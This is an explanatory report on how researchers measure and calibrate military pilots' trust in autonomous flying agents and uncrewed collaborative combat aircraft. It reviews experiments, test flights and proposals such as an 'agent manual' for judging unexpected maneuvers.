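The first indicator was disengagement, when the pilot stopped the agent. Disengagements are easy to identify, but they are rare if the agent flies well, so they provide little information about the pilot's trust in the minutes between them.

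The cross-check ratio compares the attention a pilot gives to checking on the agent with the attention left for other work. In its simplest form, the ratio compares time, so a pilot who spends 15 seconds of a minute watching the fight and 45 on the mission task has a ratio of one to three. If the ratio rises to one to one, the pilot may be losing confidence in the agent. But a good pilot also checks more often when an opponent gets close, however reliable the agent is.

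The third indicator was workload, which the team estimated continuously during the flight. The laboratory's tools for this included a sensor that tracks blood oxygen. The reasoning is that a pilot who doubts the agent has to fly the fight mentally as well as do the mission task, which takes effort. The fight itself and the cockpit can also raise workload. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a thesis that Schnell supervised, Thompson (2022) studied how workload responded to the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's other tasks and the information on display. Researchers would have to account for all of these to isolate the workload that comes from distrust.

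Highland and colleagues report that they could measure the three indicators in real time, which is difficult in a cramped, maneuvering jet, and that results from conventional questionnaires supported the indicators. But this support is somewhat circular, because the weaknesses of questionnaires were a main reason for wanting objective measures. An indicator that agrees with a questionnaire shares whatever errors the questionnaire contains, and if the two disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong.

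The sample was also small. Even if every pilot flew all nine scenarios, the 81 runs would come from only nine people, and people differ widely in how often they look around and how their hearts respond to stress. Test-school pilots may also check a new system more than squadron pilots would, because their job is to look for faults.

Highland and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot yet use the measures to distinguish appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust. A pilot who rarely checks on an agent trusts it appropriately if the agent is excellent, but overtrusts it if the agent is poor. The readings from the pilot's eyes, heart and hands could be the same in both cases. Adding more sensors to the pilot would not reveal the difference, because it lies in the agent.

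### Who was flying the L-29

Highland and colleagues describe an agent controlling the pilot's aircraft, but a person almost certainly moved the controls. The laboratory flew its trust experiments in the L-29 Delfin, a two-seat jet trainer. It owned two, both fitted with cockpit sensors. TWZ reports that in the L-29 flights for ACE, a safety pilot in the front seat made the control inputs based on the AI's decisions. To the pilot under study, it was as if the AI were flying. Smith and Schnell (2026) say in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* that the agents in their own live flights, which tested a system for guiding pilots' attention, were "simulated to be in control."

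Researchers who study self-driving cars often use a similar arrangement, which they call a Wizard of Oz experiment because a hidden person does the machine's work. The pilots felt the turns and faced some of the risks of flight, which a ground simulator cannot provide, and the researchers did not have to certify learned software to fly a jet. The L-29 flights were already under way by early 2021, well over a year before an agent first controlled the X-62A.

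The readings may partly reflect trust in the safety pilot. The pilot under study knew that a qualified person sat in front and would presumably prevent a crash. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, and this arrangement removed some of it. Because a person carried out the agent's decisions, the pilot under study also never experienced the abrupt control movements that a learned agent can produce. If any of the pilots guessed who was flying, their readings would be even harder to interpret.

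Despite these problems, the flights showed that the instruments worked in the air and that pilots could do a second task during a dogfight. The X-62A is better suited to studying trust in an agent that is actually flying. According to DARPA, the Test Pilot School held a "Trust Capstone" event in simulators in January 2023 to see how well pilots and agents agreed, and planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year.

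### A running trust score for CCAs

In a study at CAE, a flight simulator maker, Scielzo and Lin (2025) examined trust in several uncrewed jets to report what they have found, which is different from trust in an agent to fly one's own jet. The study, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four simulated collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). Half were military pilots, with an average of about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience.

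Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes to find and destroy enemy air defenses. Each mission had five contacts that could be real targets or decoys. The tablet combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score for each contact, and a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could follow the recommendation, reject it, or open the individual aircraft's readings to check for themselves. After each decision, a message showed whether they had been right.

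Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet whenever they liked, and the rating control blinked if they had not used it for 45 seconds. Hartzler and colleagues had introduced this running score in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where people who reported high trust were more likely to behave as if they trusted the system. For most of the new analysis, Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings entered close to the messages about right and wrong decisions. This weighting makes the score more sensitive to changes in trust, but also to momentary pleasure or annoyance at the result.

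Mean trust on a five-point scale was 3.82 in the two missions with good or initially good recommendations and 2.37 in the two with bad or initially bad ones. This large difference confirms that the score responds to the quality of the recommendations, at least when quality varies from nearly perfect to nearly useless and participants learn the truth within minutes. In a war, however, a pilot may never find out whether a destroyed contact was a decoy.

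In one mission, the first three of five recommendations were bad and the last two good, and trust did not differ significantly from trust in a mission where all five were bad. In another, the first three were good and the last two bad, and trust did not differ significantly from trust in a mission where all five were good. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust and that later changes in accuracy had little effect on it.

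The missions also differed in total accuracy. The mixed mission that started well had three good recommendations and the one that started badly had two, but a rough calculation suggests that this does not explain the result. If trust were simply 4 after every good recommendation and 2 after every bad one, it would average 4 in the all-good mission, 3.2 in the mission that started well, 2.8 in the one that started badly and 2 in the all-bad mission. The two mixed missions should then have been the most alike, but they differed significantly. Anchoring is therefore a reasonable interpretation, although a mission's average does not show how trust changed within it. The paper's design table and text also give different orders of recommendations for two of the missions, and the results fit the text.

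If a pilot's trust stays fixed after the first few recommendations, it has poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, because it does not follow changes in the system's capability. In this study, though, the effect did not last long. Each new mission seemed to reset people's trust, perhaps because the system had been unpredictable.

### Trust scores and performance

Scielzo and Lin expected people with higher trust to perform better. The running score did not significantly predict how accurately people identified targets or how often they followed recommendations, though the correlations were positive. The paper's discussion describes the score as related to performance, a stronger claim than the results support.

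A questionnaire after each mission did better, correlating at 0.41 with identification accuracy and 0.48 with following recommendations. It could account for about 17 percent of the variation in accuracy and 23 percent of the variation in following recommendations (the squares of the correlations). But people already knew how they had done when they filled it in, so good performance may have raised their trust. Good recommendations would also have raised both trust and performance, even if neither affected the other.

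The study was also meant to use bodily signals, but most of that data was lost. The simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal from the wrist sensors, and mistakes in the procedure left usable heart data only for the pilots. Scielzo and Lin compared the logarithm of heart rate within 30 seconds of each right-or-wrong message with its value at other times. The average difference was 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. This difference was statistically significant, probably because a heart sensor produces so many readings, but it is far too small to reveal one pilot's trust at one moment. Simply reading the message could also have caused it.

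### Predicting trust from the body

Rindfuss and colleagues made a more thorough attempt to infer trust from physiology. They recorded heart activity, breathing, sweating, eye movements, button clicks and brain activity, which they measured both electrically and through blood oxygen. Their 12 participants sat at a screen and worked with a simulated system that examined satellite data for signs of troop movements, rather than flying a mission as pilots.

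Each participant worked with four versions of the system on different days. The versions were right either 67 or 84 percent of the time, and their explanations were either terse or in natural language. Participants could accept a classification or review the data behind it, and they reported their trust on a sliding scale. The experiment produced 2,304 observations, or 192 per participant.

The team fitted a linear model to part of the data and tested it on trials it had not used. They measured its accuracy with

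*Q*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)²/Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the trust a person reported, *ŷ* is the model's prediction and *ȳ* is the average. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Theirs scored 0.64, so its squared errors were 36 percent as large as those from predicting the average. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the model's typical error would be about 12 points. That is good enough to distinguish high trust from low trust most of the time.

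However, the new trials came from the same 12 people. The model could also use background information, such as personality and experience, which can nearly identify each person in so small a group. If the model learns that one person usually gives ratings around 80 and another around 40, it can score well without using any signal from the body. Rindfuss and colleagues say future work should test the model on new participants. An air force would need it to work on new pilots, or would have to collect many hours of data from each one first.

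Because the sliding-scale ratings served as the correct answers, even a model that worked on everyone would predict only what people say about their trust. The Army study gives reason to doubt that what they say indicates how they will behave.

### Aviators whose stated trust did not predict what they did

Ranes and colleagues tested 17 active-duty Army aviators, who had an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. Working on a computer, the aviators had to monitor systems, answer radio calls, track a target and manage fuel-like resources all at once. They could hand any task to automation whenever they wanted, and the system sometimes prompted them to do so when their performance slipped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, with automation that was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

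Aviators who were generally inclined to trust technology reported more trust in this system. But neither kind of stated trust predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they chose to turn it on, or whether they followed the prompts. The type of task mattered much more. Aviators turned on the automation themselves in 87 percent of trials for managing resources and 75 percent for tracking, compared with 37 percent for radio calls and 35 percent for monitoring. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

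The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. Using the automation improved performance by about one point for every additional 10 percent of the time it was on. It did not make the work feel easier, possibly because the aviators kept watching it.

This result casts serious doubt on predicting a pilot's behavior from a questionnaire, but it does not show that trust has no effect. With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The aviators also risked only points in a five-minute computer task, so even someone who distrusted the automation had little reason not to use it.

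The Army result seems to conflict with those from CAE, where people who reported more trust also followed more recommendations. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this. CAE's participants were deciding whether to believe a claim about a target, so their opinion of the system's accuracy directly affected their decision. The Army's aviators were deciding whether to give up a chore, and a busy person may hand over a chore even to automation they have doubts about. A dogfighting agent is similar to the Army's automation because it frees the pilot for other work. Pilots need both kinds of trust in CCAs, which take over the flying and also report what they find.

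### Comparing interventions with the need for them

An example shows what researchers would need to record to tell whether a pilot's reliance on an agent is well calibrated. Suppose the agent flies 100 mock dogfights with each of four pilots on board and needs help in exactly 10 of each pilot's fights.

| Pilot | Times the pilot took over | Needed help and got it | Needed help and did not get it | Taken over needlessly |
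|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Pilots A and B each took over ten times, as often as the agent needed help, but pilot B missed eight of the ten dangerous fights and interrupted eight good ones. Comparing only totals would make both pilots look perfectly calibrated. Taking over in ten fights at random would catch one dangerous fight on average, so pilot B did little better than chance. Pilot B has the right amount of trust overall but trusts the agent in the wrong fights, which Lee and See would call poor specificity. Pilot C's record suggests undertrust and pilot D's suggests overtrust, though pilot D might also have been too busy to notice the danger.

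"Needing help" also has to mean that the pilot would have done better. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation by a senior scientist at SoarTech, adopts a definition from the researchers Okamura and Yamada that makes this exact. Let *P*ₐᵤₜₒ be the agent's chance of success in a situation, *P*ₘₐₙ the pilot's chance when flying manually, and *P*ₜᵣᵤₛₜ the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance. Then

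overtrust: *P*ₜᵣᵤₛₜ > *P*ₘₐₙ > *P*ₐᵤₜₒ

undertrust: *P*ₜᵣᵤₛₜ < *P*ₘₐₙ < *P*ₐᵤₜₒ

A pilot overtrusts the agent if the pilot would succeed 80 percent of the time and the agent 70 percent, but the pilot believes the agent would succeed 90 percent of the time. If the agent would really succeed 95 percent of the time, the pilot's estimate of 90 is slightly wrong but leads to the right decision, so the definition does not count it as a fault. The definition does not account for the fact that a pilot who flies manually has to neglect the rest of the battle, which can make it right to leave a slightly worse agent in control.

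Researchers can estimate *P*ₜᵣᵤₛₜ from the pilot, but they need another source for *P*ₐᵤₜₒ because once a pilot takes over, nobody sees what the agent would have done. In the Iowa simulator, researchers avoided this problem by deciding in advance which fights would go badly. Engineers can also replay a real fight in simulation with the agent left on. SoarTech planned for a third party to estimate the agent's chances from its record in similar situations. Taylor reports that the chance of winning was "challenging to compute" and had to be reliable to be useful. The agents' developers also supplied different kinds of data, so an estimate that worked for one agent might not be available for another.

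### What a valid measure would have to show

A convincing test of a trust measure would vary the agent's quality and the pilot's workload separately. Pilots could fly with a good agent and a poor one, each during an easy mission task and a hard one, without knowing which agent they had. Measured trust should fall when the agent gets worse, once the pilot has had time to notice, and stay roughly level when only the mission task gets harder. Scielzo and Lin varied both, adding hostile boats to some missions to increase workload, but they suspect the boats were not demanding enough. Until an experiment like this succeeds, either lower trust or a heavier workload could explain why pilots check the agent more often or why their heart rate rises.

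The measure should also predict something it has not already recorded, such as whether a new pilot will take over at the next difficult moment. Its predictions should be better than those based on how busy the pilot is, which was the more useful predictor of whether the Army's aviators followed a prompt. The agent should actually be flying, and the pilot should have something real at stake.

To identify overtrust, researchers would have to compare their readings of a pilot's trust with an independent estimate of how well the agent performs in the same kind of situation. They would need a new estimate whenever the software changed, because an update could turn calibrated trust into overtrust even if the pilot's behavior stayed the same.

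CCAs make a pilot's gaze harder to interpret. In the L-29, looking out at the fight was separate from the mission task, so the cross-check ratio had a fairly clear meaning. A pilot whose CCAs are tens of kilometers away uses the same display to check on them and to command them, so looking at it could mean doubt or ordinary work. Opening one aircraft's raw sensor readings, as people could in the CAE simulator, is a more specific sign of checking. It also shows which aircraft the pilot doubts, whereas an average across four CCAs could look normal even if the pilot was ignoring the one that needed help.

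## What raises, lowers and corrects trust

Researchers and air forces try to change how much pilots trust software by giving them better displays, more experience and different training. Most of this work is meant to raise trust, but a good method should also lower a pilot's trust in software that performs poorly.

### What the pilot sees

Smith and Schnell tested an attention-calibration system meant to help pilots divide their attention well between an agent and their other work. During live air combat maneuvers with an agent supposedly in control, the pilots worked on non-flying tasks related to the fight, both with and without the system. With the system, their overall task performance and trust rose and their workload fell. The study's abstract doesn't report how large these changes were.

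The pilots' higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated. If the system had only led them to stop watching the agent, they would have had more time for their other tasks, found the work easier and probably reported more trust, and nothing would have gone wrong as long as the agent flew safely. The system may instead have drawn their attention to the fight when it mattered, which would be a real improvement. To tell which happened, researchers would have to include fights that go badly and compare how quickly pilots notice the trouble with the system on and off. They would also need a real agent with a known record, because the agent in these flights only appeared to be in control and had no reliability of its own for the pilots' trust to match.

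SoarTech, the company that modeled pilots' trust for DARPA, tried showing pilots more about the agent itself. Taylor describes three cues that the company added to a virtual-reality version of a pilot's helmet display:

| Cue | What it showed | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Whether the agent assessed the fight as offensive, neutral or defensive, and the trend | Pilots found it useful, though some wanted it only when defensive |
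| Win estimate | Chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, from a separate assessor | Hard to compute reliably |
| Maneuver warning | Direction and strength of the coming turn, with a voice alert for high g | Not fully working when pilots tried it |

The company learned it had to slow the display because the agent could reassess the fight several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow. Taylor also warns that a poor display can lower trust in an agent that performs well.

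Some evidence from outside air combat suggests that cues can correct trust as well as raise it. Taylor summarizes an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which people calibrated their trust better when a cue alerted them that they were probably trusting too much or too little than when they had no cue. McGuirl and Sarter found that a continually updated display of a system's confidence worked better than a single figure for its overall reliability. Taylor draws the "counterintuitive" conclusion that a display must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the system less.

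A win estimate can also mislead pilots. If the display shows a 75 percent chance of winning in each of 40 fights, the pilot should win about 30 of them. If the true chance is only 60 percent, the pilot will win about 24, and luck alone can easily shift either total by three. A pilot would therefore need dozens of fights at the same reading to notice that the estimate was too high, so engineers have to check it before pilots rely on it.

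### One faulty aircraft among four

A pilot with several uncrewed aircraft may lose confidence in all of them after seeing one make a mistake. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion. Keller and Rice found it in a 2009 laboratory study, in which errors by unreliable parts of a system also lowered people's trust in the reliable parts.

Joseph Lyons, who had studied pilots' trust in automatic ground collision avoidance, and four colleagues looked for the effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). Each pilot monitored four CCAs in a cockpit simulator through six scenarios. All four aircraft worked perfectly in two scenarios, and one was faulty in the other four.

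The fault was mild. The aircraft lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself, according to Mator and Piper's presentation on the study, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the problem before an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one of the four aircraft to attack an important ground target, which let the team compare the pilots' behavior with their ratings of trust and mental effort.

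The faulty aircraft did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, but it required significantly more mental effort than the others. Mixing two types of aircraft, called Snake and Lion, made no significant difference. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario might not have given pilots enough reason to care about the types.

With 13 pilots, the study could detect a large pull-down effect but could easily miss a modest one. If the drop in trust varied between pilots with a standard deviation of one point on a seven-point scale, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 0.6 points either side of the average. A true drop of half a point would then be plausible even if the measured average drop were zero. Lyons said other researchers need to repeat the study with other people and in other settings.

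A more serious fault in one aircraft might also reduce the pilot's trust in more of the others. An aircraft that lags in formation is a nuisance, but one that nearly hits the pilot's own jet could make the pilot trust the whole group less.

It is also unclear whether the pilots were right to keep trusting the other three. A damaged engine in one aircraft is little reason to distrust the rest, but if the fault is in the software and all four run the same version, the others may do the same thing in the same situation. The Air Force's CCAs will share software, so a pilot who sees one make a strange decision has some reason to watch the others more closely. Trusting each function separately, which Lee and See call functional specificity, may therefore suit a fleet of CCAs better than judging each aircraft separately. For example, a pilot might trust all four aircraft less to fly in formation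 but trust their sensors as much as before.

Pilots who reported higher trust in an aircraft also reported that using it took less mental effort. Trust may have reduced their effort, but a fault in the aircraft could have produced the same pattern by lowering trust and giving pilots more to watch. If so, raising trust without fixing the fault would reduce effort only by getting pilots to ignore a real problem.

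### Handing over one task at a time

Pilots can gain experience with software in small steps. Javorsek pointed out that carmakers had introduced driver assistance features gradually, which let them check the software's performance while drivers learned to trust it. Air combat research was trying to go almost directly to full autonomy. Javorsek wanted to begin with features that assist the pilot, such as automatic gun aiming.

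Strafing, or attacking a ground target with a fighter's gun, requires the pilot to hold the aiming mark on the target while diving toward the ground. The Digitally Enhanced Aiming Through Control Law, or Death Claw, takes over the last part of this task by having the autopilot point the aircraft when the pilot engages the gun. According to Aviation Week's *Death Claw*, the idea was about 40 years old when Bill Gray of the Test Pilot School revived it in 2017. Gray realized the school could test it with a fairly simple change to VISTA, the aircraft that later became the X-62A. The team built a basic version within four months.

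Flight tests took place in November 2017. Javorsek reports large improvements in performance and unanimously positive comments from pilots. Trimble writes in *USAF Death Claw Shows New Way To Speed Development* that the tests proved the autopilot was a better shot than the pilot.

Death Claw gives a pilot good conditions for calibrating trust. The pilot still chooses the target and the moment to attack, hands over a familiar task for a few seconds, and can tell within one pass, from where the rounds landed, whether the software aimed badly. A decision about tactics is much harder to judge because its effects may appear minutes later, mixed with the effects of everyone else's decisions. However, the favorable comments came from tests run by the school that had invented the system, and squadron pilots might be less enthusiastic.

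The small steps were also slow. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works was developing an operational version within two years of the demonstration. But in early 2023, Defense Daily's *USAF Finishes Flight Tests of F-16 Autonomous Gun System* reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory was still considering the system for future integration. More than five years after the first flights, the feature had apparently not reached the squadrons even though pilots liked it and it outperformed them, so something other than their trust was holding it back.

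A CCA has no pilot on board to hand over one task at a time, but its developers can still start with easy tasks. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use the aircraft. Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, reports that Jensen's unit treats the mission software like a student pilot. The software has to hold its position and avoid other traffic before it attempts complex tactics. But Scielzo and Lin found that a system's early accuracy anchored people's trust within a mission. If the same happens over months of training, a run of easy successes could leave pilots with too much trust when the harder tasks begin.

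### Simulators and live flight

Most pilots will probably first work with CCAs in a simulator. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who flew in the X-62A, argued in July 2026 that people "have to accumulate a basis for trust over time." Military Times reports that he considers simulations with people in the cockpits the best tool for learning to use the aircraft, because pilots can complete many more trials than they could in the air. Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics* describes a demonstration in which F-35 pilots used touch-screen tablets to direct several simulated CCAs against complex threats. The Navy says that pilots can fly more sorties in its simulators in a week than on open-air ranges in a year.

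Kendall said that in the Air Force's simulations, pilots with CCAs were beating those without them and "not losing any manned fighters." He also recalled asking a group developing CCA tactics why the aircraft met so little resistance. A young fighter pilot answered that CCAs were going to save pilots' lives.

These results give pilots a reason to want CCAs, but they are weaker evidence that the aircraft are reliable, because a simulated CCA behaves as its programmers expect the real one to. If the real aircraft loses its data link more often or chooses worse positions than the simulated one, pilots who learned to trust it in a simulator will trust it too much at first. They may also have practiced tactics that work only with an aircraft as good as the simulated one.

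Live flights can reveal such differences, but only large ones will show up quickly. Suppose a simulated CCA completes its task 90 percent of the time and the real one succeeds in 18 of 20 flights. The observed rates are the same, but after only 20 flights, the real aircraft's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 70 percent.

Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, who teaches tactics to Navy fighter pilots, thinks pilots will have to fly with uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) to trust them. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Jbeily compares this with missile training, in which Navy pilots fire a real missile at a target drone to become comfortable with the weapon before they need it in combat. Jbeily says much of the training could still be simulated because the CCAs may be dozens or hundreds of miles away, but "there has to be some element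 of live flight." This is one instructor's view, not stated Navy policy, and the Navy had not yet decided what kind of CCA it wanted when Jbeily spoke in 2025.

Jbeily's argument is strongest for aircraft that fly close to the pilot. A simulated collision can't hurt the pilot, so the pilot lacks the vulnerability that Lee and See's definition of trust requires. A Marine aviation officer said earlier that year that keeping such drones from hitting crewed aircraft was still a challenge, and a pilot who has heard this will probably want to see real drones keep their distance. When a CCA is 100 miles away, the pilot sees only a display, whether in live flight or a simulator. Live flight would mostly add the effects of real sensors, weather and radio links, which engineers could record and put into the simulator.

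### The Experimental Operations Unit

The Air Force set up Jensen's unit in 2024 to develop tactics for CCAs while the aircraft were still changing. It became a full squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada on June 5, 2025, according to ClearanceJobs. New aircraft usually go through years of testing before ordinary squadrons can influence how they work. This can take 10 to 15 years, and Jensen wants to cut it to two or three by having operators work beside the engineers.

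In April 2026, the unit operated a prototype of the FQ-44 at Edwards Air Force Base. A combat operator, rather than an engineer or test pilot, controlled the aircraft on every sortie, Jensen said in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that operators used a rugged laptop to load the mission plan, start the automatic taxi and takeoff, and send new orders in flight. Anduril said that a handful of maintainers with a few days of training kept the aircraft flying.

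In July the unit moved on to flying CCAs with crewed aircraft from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026). In September, Trevithick's *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (2026) reported that CCAs were due to join Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise. The unit also took part in the October flight in which an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 prototype, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

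The April sorties gave operators useful practice running the aircraft but tested a fighter pilot's trust only slightly. A person at a laptop on the ground can give the CCA full attention and is in no danger if it turns the wrong way. Large exercises are a better test because many pilots who do not control the CCAs, and may know very little about their software, have to fly near them. As the Air Force officers on Cantwell's panel pointed out, every flight in a large strike force has to trust the uncrewed aircraft to stay in their assigned airspace and keep their distance.

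The panel expected trust to come from "sets and reps," or repeated practice in which pilots see the software do its job in many situations. At first, pilots asked for as much information and detailed control as possible. As they gained confidence, especially in virtual practice, they wanted less of both, which reduced their mental burden. This is consistent with growing trust, but the pilots may also have learned which data they didn't need, or even become complacent. The unit could check by introducing occasional faults and comparing how often pilots catch them with the full and reduced displays.

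Jensen also hopes to get improved software the day after operators criticize it. After each update, the unit would have to repeat a set of familiar scenarios to learn which of a pilot's earlier experiences still apply, and tell pilots what had changed.

Pilots also learn from the debrief after a flight, where they review each decision and the reason for it. Jensen wants the software's decisions explained in "pilot language" rather than engineering data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is working with the unit to add an AI assistant called ARCADE to its debriefs. ARCADE could give pilots some of what Lee and See call process information. But a fluent explanation can raise trust even if it is wrong, so the unit would have to check ARCADE's explanations against the agent's recorded data.

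### Judging a maneuver that looks wrong

In a 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, a national security website, a CCA test pilot argues that crews need to learn to handle behavior that is correct but unexpected. When an older uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its operator, it follows a fixed list of actions, so any other behavior means something is wrong. But an agent may find a good solution that nobody planned. If pilots stop it whenever it surprises them, the Air Force will have paid billions of dollars for what the test pilot calls "just another drone."

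The essay describes an incident from the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold a set altitude and speed and choose turns that kept it inside a marked area. This would have been easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot, but the agent turned inappropriately. The test pilot stepped in and ordered a heading chosen before the flight, because another unexpected turn might have caused a midair collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout the test.

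This incident supports only part of the argument. The test pilot described the turn as inappropriate, so it was a mistake that a person was right to stop rather than a good move that looked wrong. But the incident does show that a bad turn and a clever one can look the same at first.

A second, hypothetical case fits the argument better. If one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot adjusts the route slightly, but an agent might cut across the area to cover more ground. An operator who expects it to fly along the boundary could mistake this for a fault.

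The test pilot proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to any aircraft running the same software. It would classify tasks by their difficulty for the agent, which can differ greatly from their difficulty for a person. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to an area of another shape. The manual would express risks as probabilities and account for how much attention the operator can spare. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for CCAs, but the test pilot, who reviewed them, says no existing guidance teaches operators to judge whether an agent that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken."

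The test pilot rejects three alternatives. Senior leaders should not order units to use the aircraft in certain ways, because the people who fight with the aircraft should decide what is valuable. Telling crews in aircraft manuals to expect the unexpected is too vague to help. The Pentagon should not amend its directive on autonomous weapons, because that is the wrong place for detailed rules about parts of a system.

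A simple calculation shows what the manual would need to contain. Let *p* be the chance that a surprising maneuver is a mistake, *L* the loss if the pilot lets a mistake continue, and *G* the benefit the pilot gives up by stopping a good maneuver. Stopping the agent is the better choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which means

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 maneuvers are mistakes. All 10 surprise the pilot, and so do 40 of the 990 good maneuvers. The chance *p* that a surprising maneuver is a mistake is then 10 in 50, or 20 percent. Near the crewed fighter, a mistake could kill the pilot, so the loss *L* might be 19 times the benefit *G*. The pilot should then step in whenever *p* exceeds 5 percent, and so should stop a surprising maneuver. Far from any friendly aircraft, the loss and the benefit might be equal, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. The pilot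 should let the same maneuver continue there, even though it is just as likely to be a mistake.

Pilots could not do this calculation in a fight, so the manual would have to turn it into rules they learn beforehand, such as stopping any unplanned turn toward a crewed aircraft. The Air Force would also need good, current estimates of how often the agent makes mistakes. Without them, the test pilot's proposal could replace undertrust with overtrust, because a manual that teaches pilots to accept surprises could also lead them to excuse real faults.

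### Whether trust should be the goal

An air force could buy capable autonomous aircraft and waste them if it does not deliberately build pilots' trust in them. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, made this case in a 2022 report covered by Losey (2022) in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*. She argued that CCAs' effectiveness in combat would depend mainly on how well they worked with people, and less on their weapons and sensors, so they would be less effective if pilots did not fully trust them. She wanted operators involved in development from an early stage and given the tools to understand how the aircraft should perform. A pilot with doubts might keep a CCA too far back or spend the fight checking on it, and would then have been better off without it.

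Kendall worries about institutions as well as pilots. He expects setbacks when CCAs join the Air Force's largest exercises, and fears that the service will use those setbacks as an excuse to back away from CCAs. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, argues that an 85 percent solution operators can use today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. That is reasonable if the missing 15 percent is extra range or a convenient display, but much less so if it is the software's ability to avoid other aircraft in the exercise.

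The objection to all this is that no one should build trust in the software before showing that it deserves it. A pleasant display or a series of easy demonstrations can raise trust without improving the agent. Pilots who come to trust a poor agent will check it less often and miss more of its mistakes. Javorsek, who wanted much more supervised flying, contrasted calibrated trust with "blind faith." An article from the U.S. Naval Institute proposes certifying agents much as the Navy certifies aviators. Pilots can trust a stranger who wears the Navy's wings because they know what training and tests the wings require. An agent's certificate would apply only to particular software, a particular aircraft and a particular mission, just as an F/A-18 pilot is not automatically qualified to fly a P-8 patrol aircraft.

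The same article also recommends introducing pilots to autonomous aircraft in flight school, before they need them in combat. It evidently treats testing the agent and familiarizing the pilot as compatible, and for much of the work they are. They conflict over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Proof could take a very long time, and much of the useful evidence comes from operators using the aircraft, so pilots have to rely on the software to some extent before anyone can say exactly how good it is.

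They can do this sensibly by starting where a failure would do little harm, such as on flights well away from crewed aircraft, and relying on the software for more as its record grows. The objectors are right that a study or exercise that reports only that trust went up has not shown that pilots are better off. It should also report whether pilots stepped in at the right times. The Air Force has a practical reason to insist on this, because operators' feedback will affect what a software supplier earns, and a supplier could improve that feedback by making pilots more confident without making the software more reliable.

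## How a pilot gives orders, and who decides to fire

The pilot of a crewed fighter gives a CCA a task, such as patrolling an area or intercepting a contact, and software on the uncrewed jet works out how to fly it. Engineers call this supervisory control. It works only if the jet receives the order the pilot meant to give and the pilot learns of problems in time. Orders to attack also go through the display and the datalink, so both affect how much the pilot knows when approving a shot.

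### From the cockpit to the uncrewed jet

The clearest public description of this path comes from reports on a test over Nevada on October 21, 2025. An F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that stands in for a CCA. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that the pilot used a tablet. The order passed from the tablet to a module on the F-22 called GRACE, which makes it easier to add new software to the fighter, including software for directing drones, according to The War Zone's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. The order then went out from GRACE over a datalink. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* reports that L3Harris, a defense electronics company, made the datalink and the radios.

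Suppose the pilot wants the uncrewed jet to intercept a contact to the north. The pilot touches the contact's symbol and picks the task from a menu. The message to the jet contains a goal and perhaps some limits, such as an area to stay inside. Because it contains no stick movements, it can be short, and a gap of a few seconds in the link does little harm. The agent on the uncrewed jet plans a route and starts flying it, with run-time assurance as a safeguard. The jet then reports its position and what it is doing, and the pilot's display updates.

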